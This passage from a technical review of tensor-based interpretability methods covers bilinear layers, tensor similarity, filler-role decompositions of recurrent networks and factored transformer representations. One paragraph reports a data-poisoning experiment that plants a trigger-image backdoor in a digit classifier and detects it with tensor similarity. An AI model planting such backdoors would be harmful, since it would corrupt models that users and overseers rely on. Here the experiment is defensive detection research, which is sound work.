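In one of the games, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. The team trained a probe, a linear classifier applied to the network's internal activity, on 2,000 mazes with cheese at a particular position and 2,000 without any. They then decomposed the layer before the probe, using the probe's main component as the output direction. Together, the leading positive and negative eigenfilters seemed to detect the cheese. The positive one responded to many patterns but most strongly to the cheese, and the negative one reduced the response to the other patterns.

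This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is a set of plots for mazes with and without cheese. The component that Oozeer and colleagues decomposed accounted for only 30 per cent of the variance in the probe's weights. They did not report removing these two eigenfilters to see whether the mouse could still locate the cheese.

They did remove eigenfilters in other tests, but one of those tests could not have failed. In it, they kept only the two largest eigenfilters for each output channel, and the agent solved mazes as well as before. A single channel multiplies two linear functions of a patch, so its interaction matrix has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, and keeping two eigenfilters leaves the channel unchanged.

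The results for the final layer are more informative because each of the agent's actions had many sizeable eigenvalues and one very large one, so removing the smaller ones was a real change. The agent still solved nearly every maze with only one eigenvector per action. This shows that the last step of its decision is much simpler than it appears from the weights, but the researchers did not establish what those eigenvectors detect. They found that, for eigenvectors in general, the inputs that activated them most strongly tended to be uninformative.

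### Verdict: explanatory use

Pearce and colleagues don't say how they found the negation circuit, but they needed the autoencoder features before they could tabulate any interactions. Oozeer and colleagues likewise started with a probe trained on activations.

The tensor formalism provided the three-index array and a rule for rewriting it in terms of features. For a single output feature, the rule reduces to the matrix expression f_bᵀ Q f_c, which is just as short. The eigenvectors, the conversion of TinyLlama and the quadratic approximations don't need a third index either.

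Nobody has reported finding the same negation circuit with another method, which is unsurprising because Pearce and colleagues trained the model themselves. The circuit is a new description of how that model combines two kinds of feature, but they didn't test it causally. The maze agent's action eigenvectors passed a causal test, but nobody has explained them. None of these studies therefore produced a circuit that was both previously unknown and causally confirmed. Researchers did use the array to give a well-organised account of how a layer builds one set of features from another. That account is more than a restatement, but they needed other methods to find the features first.

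## Stacked bilinear layers: results that use a whole tensor network

Choosing an output direction turns the three-index array of a single bilinear layer into a matrix, which ordinary matrix methods can analyze. With a second layer, choosing an output direction no longer gives a matrix. The second layer multiplies pairs of numbers that are already products of pairs of inputs, so each output is a polynomial of degree four, whose coefficients form an array with four indices.

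For the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, that array has 784⁴ entries, or about 378 billion, for each output. Merging entries that multiply the same four pixels in a different order leaves about 16 billion. A third layer raises the unmerged count to about 10²³. But a two-layer network with 256 hidden neurons per layer and ten outputs has only about 535,000 weights. A tensor network keeps the array factored into these weights and works on the factors.

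### Contracting in a good order

Let H_a be the interaction matrix of neuron a in the first layer, and Q the second layer's interaction matrix for the chosen output. The network is a tree with the same first layer on both branches:

```
             [ Q ]
            /     \
        [ H ]     [ H ]
        /   \     /   \
       i     j   k     l
```

The full array is T_ijkl = Σ_ab Q_ab (H_a)_ij (H_b)_kl. Running the network on an image never builds T, because the pixels go in at the bottom and only a vector moves up. The difficulty comes with questions about T itself, such as the sum of its squared entries. To answer this one, first compute a small table G, where G_ac is the sum of the products of matching entries in H_a and H_c. Then

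‖T‖² = trace(Q G Q G).

Suppose that the first layer computes x₁² and x₁x₂, and the second multiplies them to give x₁³x₂:

```
H₁ = | 1  0 |   H₂ = | 0    1/2 |   G = | 1  0   |   Q = | 0    1/2 |
     | 0  0 |        | 1/2  0   |       | 0  1/2 |       | 1/2  0   |
```

The trace is ¼. Four of T's 16 entries are ¼ and the rest are zero, so their squares also sum to ¼.

In the digit network, G has 65,536 entries instead of 378 billion. One doesn't need the matrices H_a either. If the first layer computes (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), then

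G = ½ [ (WWᵀ) ⊙ (VVᵀ) + (WVᵀ) ⊙ (VWᵀ) ].

Each added layer repeats the step, so computation grows linearly with depth, while the size of the full array is roughly squared with each layer. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* says that tensor theory contributes description to interpretability, not efficiency. Stacked layers are an exception, because nobody could calculate much about T without an efficient contraction.

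### Which directions matter to the whole network

In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to networks that read house numbers in street photographs. They gave each layer an extra constant input, because a three-layer network could otherwise form only products of exactly eight inputs.

| Accuracy | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
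|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 83.8% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| ReLU | 85.7% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.0% |

The ReLU baseline networks were more accurate by 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points at every depth, although the paper's abstract describes the accuracy as equal. Both kinds of network were far more accurate than a linear model, which reached 23 per cent.

They wanted to know which directions in the vectors between layers matter to the final answer. The weights of one layer can't settle this. If one layer multiplies a number by 100 and the next divides it by 100, the network behaves as before, but a singular value decomposition of either layer changes completely. Their procedure, called ODT, therefore takes the whole network into account:

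1. Orthogonalise. Starting at the input, rewrite each layer so that the coefficient arrays of its outputs are perpendicular and have length one. Move the leftover matrix up into the next layer, where it acts on both copies of the input.
2. Diagonalise. Starting at the output, compute a table for each connection between layers that measures how much every direction contributes to the full array. Its eigenvectors are the new coordinates.
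3. Truncate. Drop the directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

The number of operations grows with the number of layers times the fourth power of the width. Three layers of width 256 take about 13 billion operations, which a modern computer can do easily.

In the three-layer network, the researchers removed about 70 per cent of the directions without losing accuracy, and about 90 per cent with a small drop. They also compared the effective number of dimensions with what they got by decomposing each layer separately:

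| Position | Each layer separately | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| After layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The ODT figures look too low because the constant input accounts for much of the weight. Without it, the effective dimension is about 14 at every position. That is still a small fraction of the network's width, and the layer-by-layer decomposition did not show this.

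The new coordinates also showed that interactions with the constant made up about 90 per cent of the total size in the first two layers. Multiplying by a constant is a linear operation, so these layers mostly add up simple patterns, such as edges and rough digit shapes, and most of the multiplication between patterns happens in the third layer. This fits the accuracy figures, which rose by only 1.6 percentage points from one layer to three.

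Because the early layers were nearly linear, Dooms and colleagues could trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels, where they looked like digits. In one image of a 3 that resembled a 9, the strongest single feature supported 9, but many weaker ones counted against it, and the network classified the image as a 3 by a narrow margin.

These findings come from a trained network, though a small one that the researchers designed for this kind of analysis. ODT measures importance by coefficient size, and large coefficients could belong to products that rarely occur in real images. The truncation test addresses this for the directions that the researchers removed. They did not report testing the near-linearity directly by making the first two layers exactly linear and measuring accuracy again.

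ODT runs entirely on matrix routines. If Q₁, …, Q_h are a layer's interaction matrices after orthogonalisation, the table for the connection below it is

Σ_jk G_jk Q_j Q_k,

where G is the table for the connection above. This line is as short as the tensor version and costs the same to compute. What it leaves out is why the sum measures a direction's role in the whole network. The reason is that every other branch of the tree consists of perpendicular arrays of length one, which cancel when the network is joined to a copy of itself. To define the same quantity with a single matrix, one would have to flatten the network into a table with 256 rows and more than 10¹⁷ columns.

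### Autoencoders that reconstruct x ⊗ x

Bilinear layers can also be used to study models that aren't bilinear. If a language model represents a concept as a circle, an ordinary sparse autoencoder has to cover the circle with separate directions, and someone then has to notice that those directions belong together.

In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) trained features of the form (l · x)(r · x), where x is one of the model's internal vectors, to reconstruct x ⊗ x, the table of all products of two entries of x. The sum of several such features is also a quadratic function, which can pick out an ellipse or a cone as well as a single direction.

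For Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model whose internal vectors have 1,024 numbers, x ⊗ x has more than a million entries. The researchers avoided building it with a standard identity: the dot product of x ⊗ x and y ⊗ y is (x · y)². For x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1), the products are (1, 2, 2, 4) and (9, 3, 3, 1), whose dot product is 25, or 5². If z holds the feature activations, and the rows of L and R are the vectors l and r, the reconstruction error is

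zᵀ K z − 2 zᵀz + ‖x‖⁴, with K = (LLᵀ) ⊙ (RRᵀ).

Training the simplest version took about ten minutes on a consumer graphics card.

To look for curved structures, they trained a version that groups features, then projected the model's activity onto the three main eigenvectors of each group's matrix. The first digits of years formed an off-centre circle, and different uses of "new" formed a triangle. Other groups, including one for negated verbs, were closer to straight lines. They inspected about 50 candidates and published the most interesting, but estimated that roughly half had some nonlinear structure. The first four features, shown without selection, were less tidy. One of them combined words such as "world" and "global" with "believe" and "think".

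The researchers say these subspaces come solely from the autoencoder's weights. The weights alone do determine which subspaces are chosen, but the autoencoder learned those weights from the model's activity, and the circle appears only in a plot of that activity.

In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) followed up by studying how common such structures are in Qwen 3.5. They compared features made from one squared projection, features that combine a few squared projections from a shared pool, and unrestricted quadratic features. The combined features reconstructed the model's activity better than the single-projection ones, and five dimensions captured most combined features well. Unrestricted features reconstructed it best, but spread over so many dimensions that they were hard to interpret. In one combined feature, uses of "drug" lay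 between coffee, smoking and alcohol. Another separated "in" before a time from "in" before a place.

Individual features varied a great deal between autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty. The features matched by 15 to 50 per cent, while the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90 per cent at similar levels of sparsity. The evidence for any particular circle or cluster is therefore weaker than the evidence that many concepts need several dimensions. Dooms and colleagues have not yet tested whether removing these features changes the model's behaviour, and they list this test as the most promising next step.

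These are tentative discoveries about existing language models, made with a new tool. The tool doesn't need tensors, since x ⊗ x is the matrix xxᵀ, and the code multiplies ordinary matrices. It also uses a single bilinear encoder, so the problem of depth doesn't arise. Other teams had already found multi-dimensional features by analysing activations directly. The tensor view mainly helped the researchers choose what to reconstruct.

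### Comparing two networks through their weights

Two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function. Suppose one neuron computes (2x₁)(x₂) and another computes (x₂)(2x₁). Listed in order, their weights are (2, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2, 0). These vectors are perpendicular, so comparing the raw weights gives a similarity of 0 even though the neurons compute the same function.

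Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, compare the coefficient arrays instead. If A and B are the arrays of two networks, their tensor similarity is

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖),

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Before comparing the arrays, the method averages the entries that multiply the same inputs in a different order. Swapping W and V, reordering the hidden neurons, or doubling one factor and halving the other then makes no difference. Nor does a change of coordinates between two layers that the next layer reverses.

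They also derive a version that averages over random inputs from a normal distribution. For single outputs xᵀQx and xᵀPx without biases, the average product of the two outputs is

2 trace(QP) + trace(Q) trace(P).

The measure therefore needs no dataset, though it assumes a particular distribution of inputs. On a toy task, its correlation with similarity measured from actual outputs was above 0.9 for eight of nine input distributions. The correlation was 0.61 for the ninth, in which one input was always −10 and some of the weights hardly mattered.

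A score of 1 is meant to guarantee that two networks compute the same function, up to a positive factor, and the reverse. For deep networks only the first half holds. Averaging over every order of the inputs would mean building the full array, so the researchers average within each layer separately. Here is a case where that isn't enough:

```
network A:   x₁² and x₂², then multiply them    →  x₁²x₂²
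network B:   x₁x₂, then square it               →  x₁²x₂²
```

The arrays of A and B have no nonzero entries in common, so the layer-by-layer calculation gives a score of 0 for two networks that always give the same output. A low score between deep networks may mean only that they split the same computation across their layers differently.

### What the comparison detected

Three of the four main experiments used a single bilinear layer, for which the measure reduces to comparing interaction matrices. In one of these, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network on house-number digits from 0 to 4, added the other digits one at a time, then removed the 9s and later restored them. When they compared only the part of the array that produces the score for 9, the network that could no longer recognize 9 resembled the networks not yet trained on it, and both were nearly perpendicular to the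 networks that could recognize it. The pattern was much fainter when they compared outputs or raw weights.

They then planted a backdoor by adding a small black diamond to 10 per cent of the training images and labelling those images as 9. The attack worked 96 per cent of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81 per cent. To measure how clearly each method separated the checkpoints before the attack from those after it, they subtracted the average similarity across the two groups from the average within them:

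| Comparison | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond worked best, but this requires knowing that the diamond is the trigger. Tensor similarity identifies the affected digit without that knowledge, though it requires a checkpoint from before the attack and doesn't reveal the diamond.

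The remaining single-layer test used addition modulo 113, a task on which networks first memorise examples and only later learn a general rule. Tensor similarity showed that the network kept reorganising after it reached perfect accuracy on new examples. The frequencies it used to represent numbers settled only near the end of training, which fits an algorithm that other researchers had already worked out.

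Only the language-model experiment needed a whole tensor network. Bilinear attention replaces the softmax with the elementwise product of two linear attention patterns. Each pattern contributes two factors of the input and the values contribute one, so one layer is a degree-five polynomial and two layers can reach degree 25. The researchers trained a two-layer bilinear attention model with 2.9 million parameters and no MLPs on about 4 billion tokens. Across 101 checkpoints, tensor similarity showed several phases with sharp transitions, while existing measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest.

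The model's handling of short word sequences also kept changing through most of training, which makes the phases plausible. But the researchers didn't identify what the model learned at any transition, and some of the apparent changes could come from computation shifting between layers. For now, tensor similarity can help find points in training worth examining.

### How well tensor-based transformers perform

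These methods would matter more if people were willing to train models that allow them. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports that bilinear attention needed about 4 per cent more data than softmax attention in 500-million-parameter models, but Riggs's own estimate of the overall difference ranges from 15 per cent worse to 10 per cent better.

The bilinear attention models had about 10 per cent more parameters, which helped them. They also ran more slowly, because softmax attention has highly optimised code, and Riggs corrected for this by treating every training step as equally fast. On long texts bilinear attention could need less compute, because its compute can grow as n d³, compared with n² d for softmax, where n is the number of tokens and d is the width of a head. For heads of width 128, it needs less compute beyond d², or about 16,000 tokens. (The post gives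 1,600, apparently by mistake.) But bilinear attention is less flexible, because the rank of its attention pattern can't exceed d², however long the text is.

Riggs acknowledged in the comments that the models also normalise their queries and keys, which no tensor network can represent exactly. The performance figures therefore come from models slightly outside the class the exact methods cover. Based on these figures, the penalty for using tensor-friendly layers appears modest at this size, but Riggs has not measured how it changes with scale. If it rose to about 50 per cent, Riggs doubts that anyone would use such a model at the frontier, though smaller models might still be worthwhile for tasks that need high reliability.

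### Verdict: working use, for one result

The researchers first decomposed the house-number network as a whole. They then found the low effective dimension and the nearly linear early layers, and saw the edges and digit shapes in plots of the result.

The formalism supplied the array for the whole network, the rule by which perpendicular branches cancel, and a decomposition that the researchers adapted from earlier algorithms for tree-shaped tensor networks. Every step can be written with matrices at similar length. That ruled out working use in the earlier cases, but in those cases the matrix version was also the obvious thing to try. Here the obvious matrix method, decomposing each layer separately, missed the structure. The short matrix formula that succeeds comes from reasoning about the full tensor, and it would probably have been much harder to find otherwise.

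Nobody has reported the same result without the formalism. The verdict is narrow, because using ordinary regression to fit a linear map to the outputs of the first two layers might have shown that those layers are nearly linear.

The work on bilinear autoencoders used tensors only for explanation. Tensor similarity relies on the tensor network to compare deep models, but that comparison has not yet led to the discovery of a new mechanism.

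## Recurrent networks decomposed into fillers and roles

In the cases so far, tensors described weights, which determine what a head or layer does to its input. The tensor product can also describe a single activation vector that represents a whole list or sentence. This idea is much older than the transformer. Cognitive scientists wanted to know how a neural network, which works with vectors, could represent symbols in a particular order, a question they call the binding problem. Adding up one vector per symbol isn't enough, because 4, 7, 2 and 2, 7, 4 give the same total.

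### Encoding 4, 7, 2

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed a general solution. Each symbol, or filler, has a vector f, and each place in the structure, or role, has a vector r. The encoding of a list is the sum of their products:

4, 7, 2 → f₄ ⊗ r₁ + f₇ ⊗ r₂ + f₂ ⊗ r₃

Each product is a table of numbers. Suppose that f₄ = (1, 0), f₇ = (1, 2) and f₂ = (0, 3), and that the roles are r₁ = (1, 0, 0), r₂ = (1, 1, 0) and r₃ = (0, 1, 1). Then the encoding is

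```
| 1  0  0 |   | 1  1  0 |   | 0  0  0 |   | 2  1  0 |
| 0  0  0 | + | 2  2  0 | + | 0  3  3 | = | 2  5  3 |
```

To read out the digit in second place, we multiply the table by the vector u₂ = (0, 1, −1), whose dot product is 1 with r₂ and 0 with the other two role vectors. The result is (1 − 0, 5 − 3) = (1, 2), which is f₇. Such a vector exists for every role as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Six positions therefore need role vectors with at least six numbers each.

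Smolensky offered this as a way to design networks. He also suggested that networks might one day learn such encodings from data, and argued that explaining them would then require this kind of analysis.

### Fitting the formula to a trained network

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested that possibility in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018). Recurrent neural networks (RNNs) read a sequence one item at a time and update a vector after each item. In this study, an encoder network turned a sequence of up to six digits into a vector of 60 numbers. A decoder network had to produce the answer from that vector alone, so the vector had to contain the digits and any information about their order that the task required.

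The formula leaves open what the roles are. McCoy and colleagues tried six schemes, which would treat 4, 7, 2 as follows:

| Scheme | 4 | 7 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Right-to-left | 3rd from end | 2nd from end | last |
| Bidirectional | 1st of 3 | 2nd of 3 | 3rd of 3 |
| Neighbours | between start and 7 | between 4 and 2 | between 7 and end |
| Tree | left, left | left, right | right |
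| Bag of words | present | present | present |

For each scheme they trained a tensor product decomposition network. It learns one vector per digit and one per role, adds up the tensor products of each digit's vector with its role's vector, flattens the resulting table into a list of numbers, and multiplies that list by a learned matrix M to get 60 numbers. Training adjusts the vectors and M to bring the result as close as possible to the encoder's vector. Smolensky's proposal did not include M, but M proved essential. On a network trained to reverse its input, no version without M was right more than 0.1 per cent of the time, while the best version with M reached 99 per cent.

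Those percentages are substitution accuracies. The researchers replaced the original encoder with the fitted formula, without retraining the decoder, and counted how often the decoder still produced the whole correct answer. This is a better test than the size of the fitting error, because an error's effect on the decoder doesn't depend only on its size.

### How the task and the decoder changed the roles

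McCoy and colleagues trained networks to copy a list, reverse it, sort it, or interleave it by taking digits alternately from the left and right ends. For ordinary left-to-right networks, the substitution accuracies were:

| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Neighbours | Tree | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 87% | 11% | 99% | 28% | 25% | 0% |
| Reverse | 6% | 99% | 100% | 18% | 20% | 0% |
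| Interleave | 27% | 18% | 99% | 63% | 36% | 0% |
| Sort | 90% | 90% | 92% | 88% | 89% | 89% |

The pattern matches what each task requires. Reversing a list requires each digit's distance from the end, and interleaving requires positions counted from both ends. Sorting doesn't depend on the original order, and the bag of words fits about as well there as any other scheme. The neighbour scheme has many more roles than the bidirectional one but fits worse on every task, so a better fit isn't simply a result of having more parameters.

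The researchers also tested networks that read in both directions and networks that combine digits in a tree. When they paired encoders and decoders of different types, the decoder largely determined the roles, although they had expected each network's roles to match its architecture. On the copying task, a left-to-right encoder paired with a tree decoder fitted tree roles (88 per cent) and almost nothing else. A tree encoder paired with a left-to-right decoder fitted bidirectional roles (87 per cent) better than tree roles (53 per cent). The tree networks receive the tree as part of their input, so it isn't surprising that some of them use it.

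With a bidirectional decoder, no scheme exceeded 57 per cent on copying. The network with a bidirectional encoder and decoder copied only 83 per cent of lists correctly itself, and the best scheme recovered 18 per cent. That network may have used roles that nobody tried, or no consistent scheme. Failures like this are useful because they show that the formula doesn't fit every network.

### Sentence encoders

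Networks trained on real sentences gave a weaker result. McCoy and colleagues took four existing models that turn a sentence into a vector, fitted the formula to each, and checked whether a classifier trained on the original vectors gave the same answers for the approximations. On movie-review sentiment, paraphrase detection and sentence similarity, structured roles had no clear advantage over a bag of words. They helped more on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither:

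| Sentence encoder | Best structured scheme | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 77% | 71% |
| SPINN | 76% | 58% |
| Stanford sentiment model | 67% | 49% |
| Skip-thought | 37% | 37% |

The figures measure how often the classifier's answers agreed. SPINN and the sentiment model both combine a sentence's words by following its grammatical tree, and tree roles fitted them best. For Skip-thought, agreement was hardly better than guessing among three answers.

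The researchers also built analogies that should hold only under particular role schemes. For example, "I see now" minus "I see" should equal "you know now" minus "you know" if roles count from the left, because both sides reduce to "now" in third place. If roles count from the right, adding "now" shifts the roles of the other words, so they no longer cancel. On these controlled sentences, all four models behaved more as if they used bidirectional or tree roles than a bag of words. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the encoders store a bag of words plus some incomplete information about structure. The information may be incomplete because, as the sorting result suggests, training does little to make a network store order when the task mostly doesn't require it.

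### Learning the roles

Choosing a role scheme by hand works only when someone can guess the right one. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) trained another network to assign the roles. For each word in the input, it chooses a weighted mixture of up to 50 role vectors, with a penalty that favours choosing just one.

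They applied it to a recurrent network trained on SCAN, an artificial task of translating commands into actions. "Jump opposite left" becomes turn left, turn left, jump. The network got 98.5 per cent of test commands right. With learned roles, the substitution accuracy was 94.8 per cent. The best hand-made scheme, based on neighbours, reached 44 per cent, and the other five stayed below 11 per cent.

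Mixtures of roles could hide a lot of complexity, and so could the role-assigning network, which reads the whole command and can base a word's role on the words around it. Soulos and colleagues therefore fixed a single role for each word and fitted the formula again, which still gave 92.4 per cent. Only 16 of the 50 roles were in use. The team then wrote 47 rules by hand for assigning them, which gave exactly the right roles for 98.7 per cent of commands. One role occurs only with the word "and", another occurs only in commands containing "after", and most of the rest mark a position within a subcommand, such as its last word. The rules are readable, though they are inelegant and would have been hard to guess in advance.

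To test whether the decoder uses these parts, Soulos and colleagues edited the encodings. They took the vector for "jump opposite left", subtracted the contribution of "opposite" in its role, and added the contribution of "around" in the same role. The decoder then produced the actions for "jump around left", a repeated series of left turns and jumps. If a replacement changed the roles of other words, the team updated those as well. The edits worked with high accuracy, even when the team made several in a row. They show that the decoder responds to individual constituents, which is much stronger evidence than a good fit. On the four sentence encoders, however, learned roles still provided no evidence of compositional structure.

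### Sixty vectors and a regression

The formula looks as if it depends on tensors, but most of these results need only a sum. M is linear, so it can act on each product separately:

M(f₄ ⊗ r₁ + f₇ ⊗ r₂ + f₂ ⊗ r₃) = v(4, 1st) + v(7, 2nd) + v(2, 3rd)

The tables are first flattened into lists. Each v is a vector of 60 numbers for one digit in one position. With ten digits and six positions, there are 60 such vectors.

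If the digit and role vectors are long enough, the tensor product places no restriction on these 60 vectors. For example, each digit can have a vector with a one in its own place and zeros elsewhere, and so can each position. Then f ⊗ r is a table with a single one, in a place that no other pair uses, so M can assign that pair any vector. Finding the best fit is then ordinary linear regression. Each sequence becomes a row of 60 zeros and ones marking which digit is in which position, so the row for 4, 7, 2 has three ones. The regression predicts the encoder's vector from that row.

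In the digit experiments, the digit and role vectors each had 20 numbers, more than enough to keep ten digits and six positions independent, so the left-to-right and right-to-left fits amounted to this regression. Bidirectional roles are a slight exception, because lists of up to six digits have 21 of them and 20-number vectors can keep only 20 independent. The decomposition network had about 24,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 3,600 in the 60 vectors, but it could not represent anything more. The fits to SCAN used role vectors of 50 numbers for 50 roles and filler vectors of 100 numbers for a small vocabulary, so the tensor form placed no real restriction on them either.

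The remaining finding is still substantial. A recurrent network applies nonlinear functions at every step, and there are about 1.1 million possible lists of one to six digits. Nothing guarantees that their encodings will be sums of vectors from a set of 210, one for each digit in each bidirectional role, yet such sums were enough for the decoder to copy 99 per cent of lists. The edits also follow from the sum, because replacing one constituent means subtracting one v and adding another, and a regression on the right pairs would supply both.

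McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the problem and demonstrate it with a control in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They built an encoder that gives each combination of letter and position its own random vector, so the vector for C in third place is unrelated to the vector for C in first place. After they trained a decoder to copy lists from these encodings, the tensor formula still fitted the encoder well. High substitution accuracy therefore can't establish that a network has one code for letters and another for positions.

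### Predicting pairs left out of the fit

The tensor form makes a stronger claim when the digit vectors are short. For a fixed position p, the map from f to M(f ⊗ r_p) is linear, so it is multiplication by some matrix M_p, and the encoding becomes

M₁f₄ + M₂f₇ + M₃f₂.

If each digit vector has only three numbers, seeing three suitable digits in third place is enough to work out M₃ and so predict the vectors for the other seven. When the ten digit vectors are independent, even nine digits give no information about the tenth.

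McCoy and colleagues had varied these lengths in 2018, on the network that reverses lists, to find workable settings. Their results also indicate how much the digits share across positions:

| Numbers per digit | Numbers per role | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 4% |
| 3 | 20 | 82% |
| 6 | 10 | 92% |
| 10 | 6 | 99% |
| 12 | 5 | 67% |
| 20 | 3 | 14% |

Three numbers per digit give 82 per cent accuracy, so the digits must have a similar arrangement in every position, apart from a linear change of coordinates. Unrelated vectors for each digit-position pair wouldn't compress this well. The positions compress much less, and accuracy falls quickly when each of the six positions is represented by fewer than six numbers.

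The 2026 paper tests the claim more directly. McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks on lists of letters, then fitted the formula only to encodings of lists without certain letter-position pairs, such as C in third place. The networks' training data included these pairs. An unrestricted regression can't estimate a missing pair's contribution, because the pair's column contains only zeros. At best, it would recover the other letters correctly and assign the leftover letters to the gaps at random. With two missing pairs, this would be right half the time.

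They also added a penalty that shrinks unneeded dimensions of the letter and role vectors to zero. With two missing pairs, the accuracies for the recurrent networks were:

| Task | Guessing the order | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 50% | 77% | 98% |
| Reverse | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Interleave | 50% | 70% | 88% |

These figures are slightly optimistic because they come from the data the team used to choose the strength of the penalty. But on separate test pairs, the recurrent networks again scored well above chance when more pairs were missing. The formula failed completely on the control encoder with unrelated pair vectors. This is the best evidence that recurrent networks reuse one code for a letter across positions, though for copying and interleaving the evidence depends partly on a restriction that plain regression lacks.

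A good fit still doesn't show that the network computes a tensor product, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that it does. In 2018 they also tried multiplying the digit and role vectors element by element. With vectors of 60 numbers, this reached 99 per cent on the reversal network, using about 4,600 adjustable numbers. The 2026 paper points out that the major rival schemes for combining fillers and roles are all special cases of a tensor product followed by a linear map. A good fit is therefore evidence for the whole family, but it can't show which scheme the network uses. It also doesn't show that the network stores everything in the formula. For example, bidirectional roles will fit a network that encodes position only from the left.

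### Analogies and probes from one fit

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) uses the formula to connect findings that other researchers made separately. Zhang and McCoy trained three kinds of recurrent network to copy or reverse lists of six symbols. The fitted formula explained about 94 per cent of the variation in the encodings. When the decoders were given the formula's approximations instead of the original encodings, they still gave the right answer 99.97 per cent of the time, so they hardly depended on the variation it left out.

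The formula explains why vectors of this kind support analogies. Writing ⟨2 1 7⟩ for the encoding of a list,

⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ ≈ ⟨2 5 7⟩,

because the contributions of 3 in first place and 0 in third place cancel, and 5 replaces 1 in second place. In Zhang and McCoy's tests, the nearest encoding was the correct one 99.2 per cent of the time. The formula also gives an account of linear probes, such as the one trained to detect cheese in the maze agent. A probe for the second symbol does the same job as u₂ in the example with 4, 7, 2, so one can build it from the fitted formula instead of training it separately.

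Both derivations are illuminating, but neither needs the tensor product. The analogy works for any sum of pair vectors, and if those vectors are linearly independent, a pseudoinverse of the matrix that lists them recovers the symbols. The same group has also looked for fillers and roles in transformers. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) did so too, in a transformer that models a board game, in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*.

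### Verdict: explanatory use

The record is unusually clear that the equation came first. Smolensky published it in 1990, and McCoy and colleagues later set out to test it on trained networks, encouraged by the analogies that others had already found in word vectors.

The formalism supplied the notation, the division into fillers and roles, and a three-part model with digit vectors, role vectors and a matrix to join them. For the main fits and the edits, a sum of one vector per filler-role pair is shorter than the tensor version and gives the same result. For the missing pairs, M₁f₄ + M₂f₇ + M₃f₂ is no longer than the tensor version and has the same consequences if the digit vectors are short.

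Nobody seems to have reached this decomposition independently, since Smolensky or McCoy was involved in every fit to recurrent networks. In the closest parallel, also from 2018, Omer Levy and colleagues argued without tensor products that a common kind of recurrent network computes weighted sums of its inputs.

The theory determined which pairs went into the regression, gave the researchers a reason to expect that edits would work, and later suggested the test with missing pairs. But anyone who had thought of regressing the encodings on digits and positions would have found the same additive structure with standard software, so the tensor product itself does not qualify as working use.

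## Transformers: tensor products or sums of separate parts

A good fit to Smolensky's formula supports a whole family of codes, so the recurrent networks were a weak test of the tensor product. A network that has to track several independent things at once provides a harder test. It could store every combination of their states in one large tensor product, or it could store each one separately, side by side. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) worked out what each option would look like inside a transformer, then trained transformers to see which one appeared.

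### Ten dimensions or 242

Suppose that two hidden switches influence the next token. From the text so far, there is an 80 per cent chance that the first is up and a 60 per cent chance that the second is. If the switches are independent, the chances of the four combinations are products:

```
               second up   second down   total
first up         0.48         0.32        0.8
first down       0.12         0.08        0.2
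total            0.60         0.40
```

A joint representation stores the four numbers in the middle of the table, which are the tensor product (0.8, 0.2) ⊗ (0.6, 0.4). A factored representation stores only the totals. Both contain the same information, because multiplying the totals gives the four numbers.

However, the two vectors need different numbers of dimensions. If the two chances are p and q, the factored vector varies in two directions, one for each. The joint vector varies in three, because its first entry is pq, which no weighted sum of p and q can reproduce. The joint vector still depends only on p and q, but its possible values form a curved surface that doesn't fit in a plane.

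A factor with three states has two free probabilities, a and b. In the joint representation of five such factors, each direction corresponds to a product of five terms, one chosen from 1, a and b for each factor. There are 3⁵ = 243 such products, one of which is the constant 1, so the vector varies in 242 dimensions. A factored representation keeps only the 5 × 2 = 10 products that involve a single factor.

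Storing only the totals works as long as each new token updates the factors separately. Shai and colleagues wrote this condition with a tensor product too. Let b₁ and b₂ be the current probabilities for two factors, written as rows, and let T₁ and T₂ be the matrices by which a given token updates them. If the matrix for the whole system is T₁ ⊗ T₂, the mixed-product property gives

(b₁ ⊗ b₂)(T₁ ⊗ T₂) = b₁T₁ ⊗ b₂T₂.

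Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one still leaves a product, and a network can predict perfectly while tracking each factor separately.

### What the transformers stored

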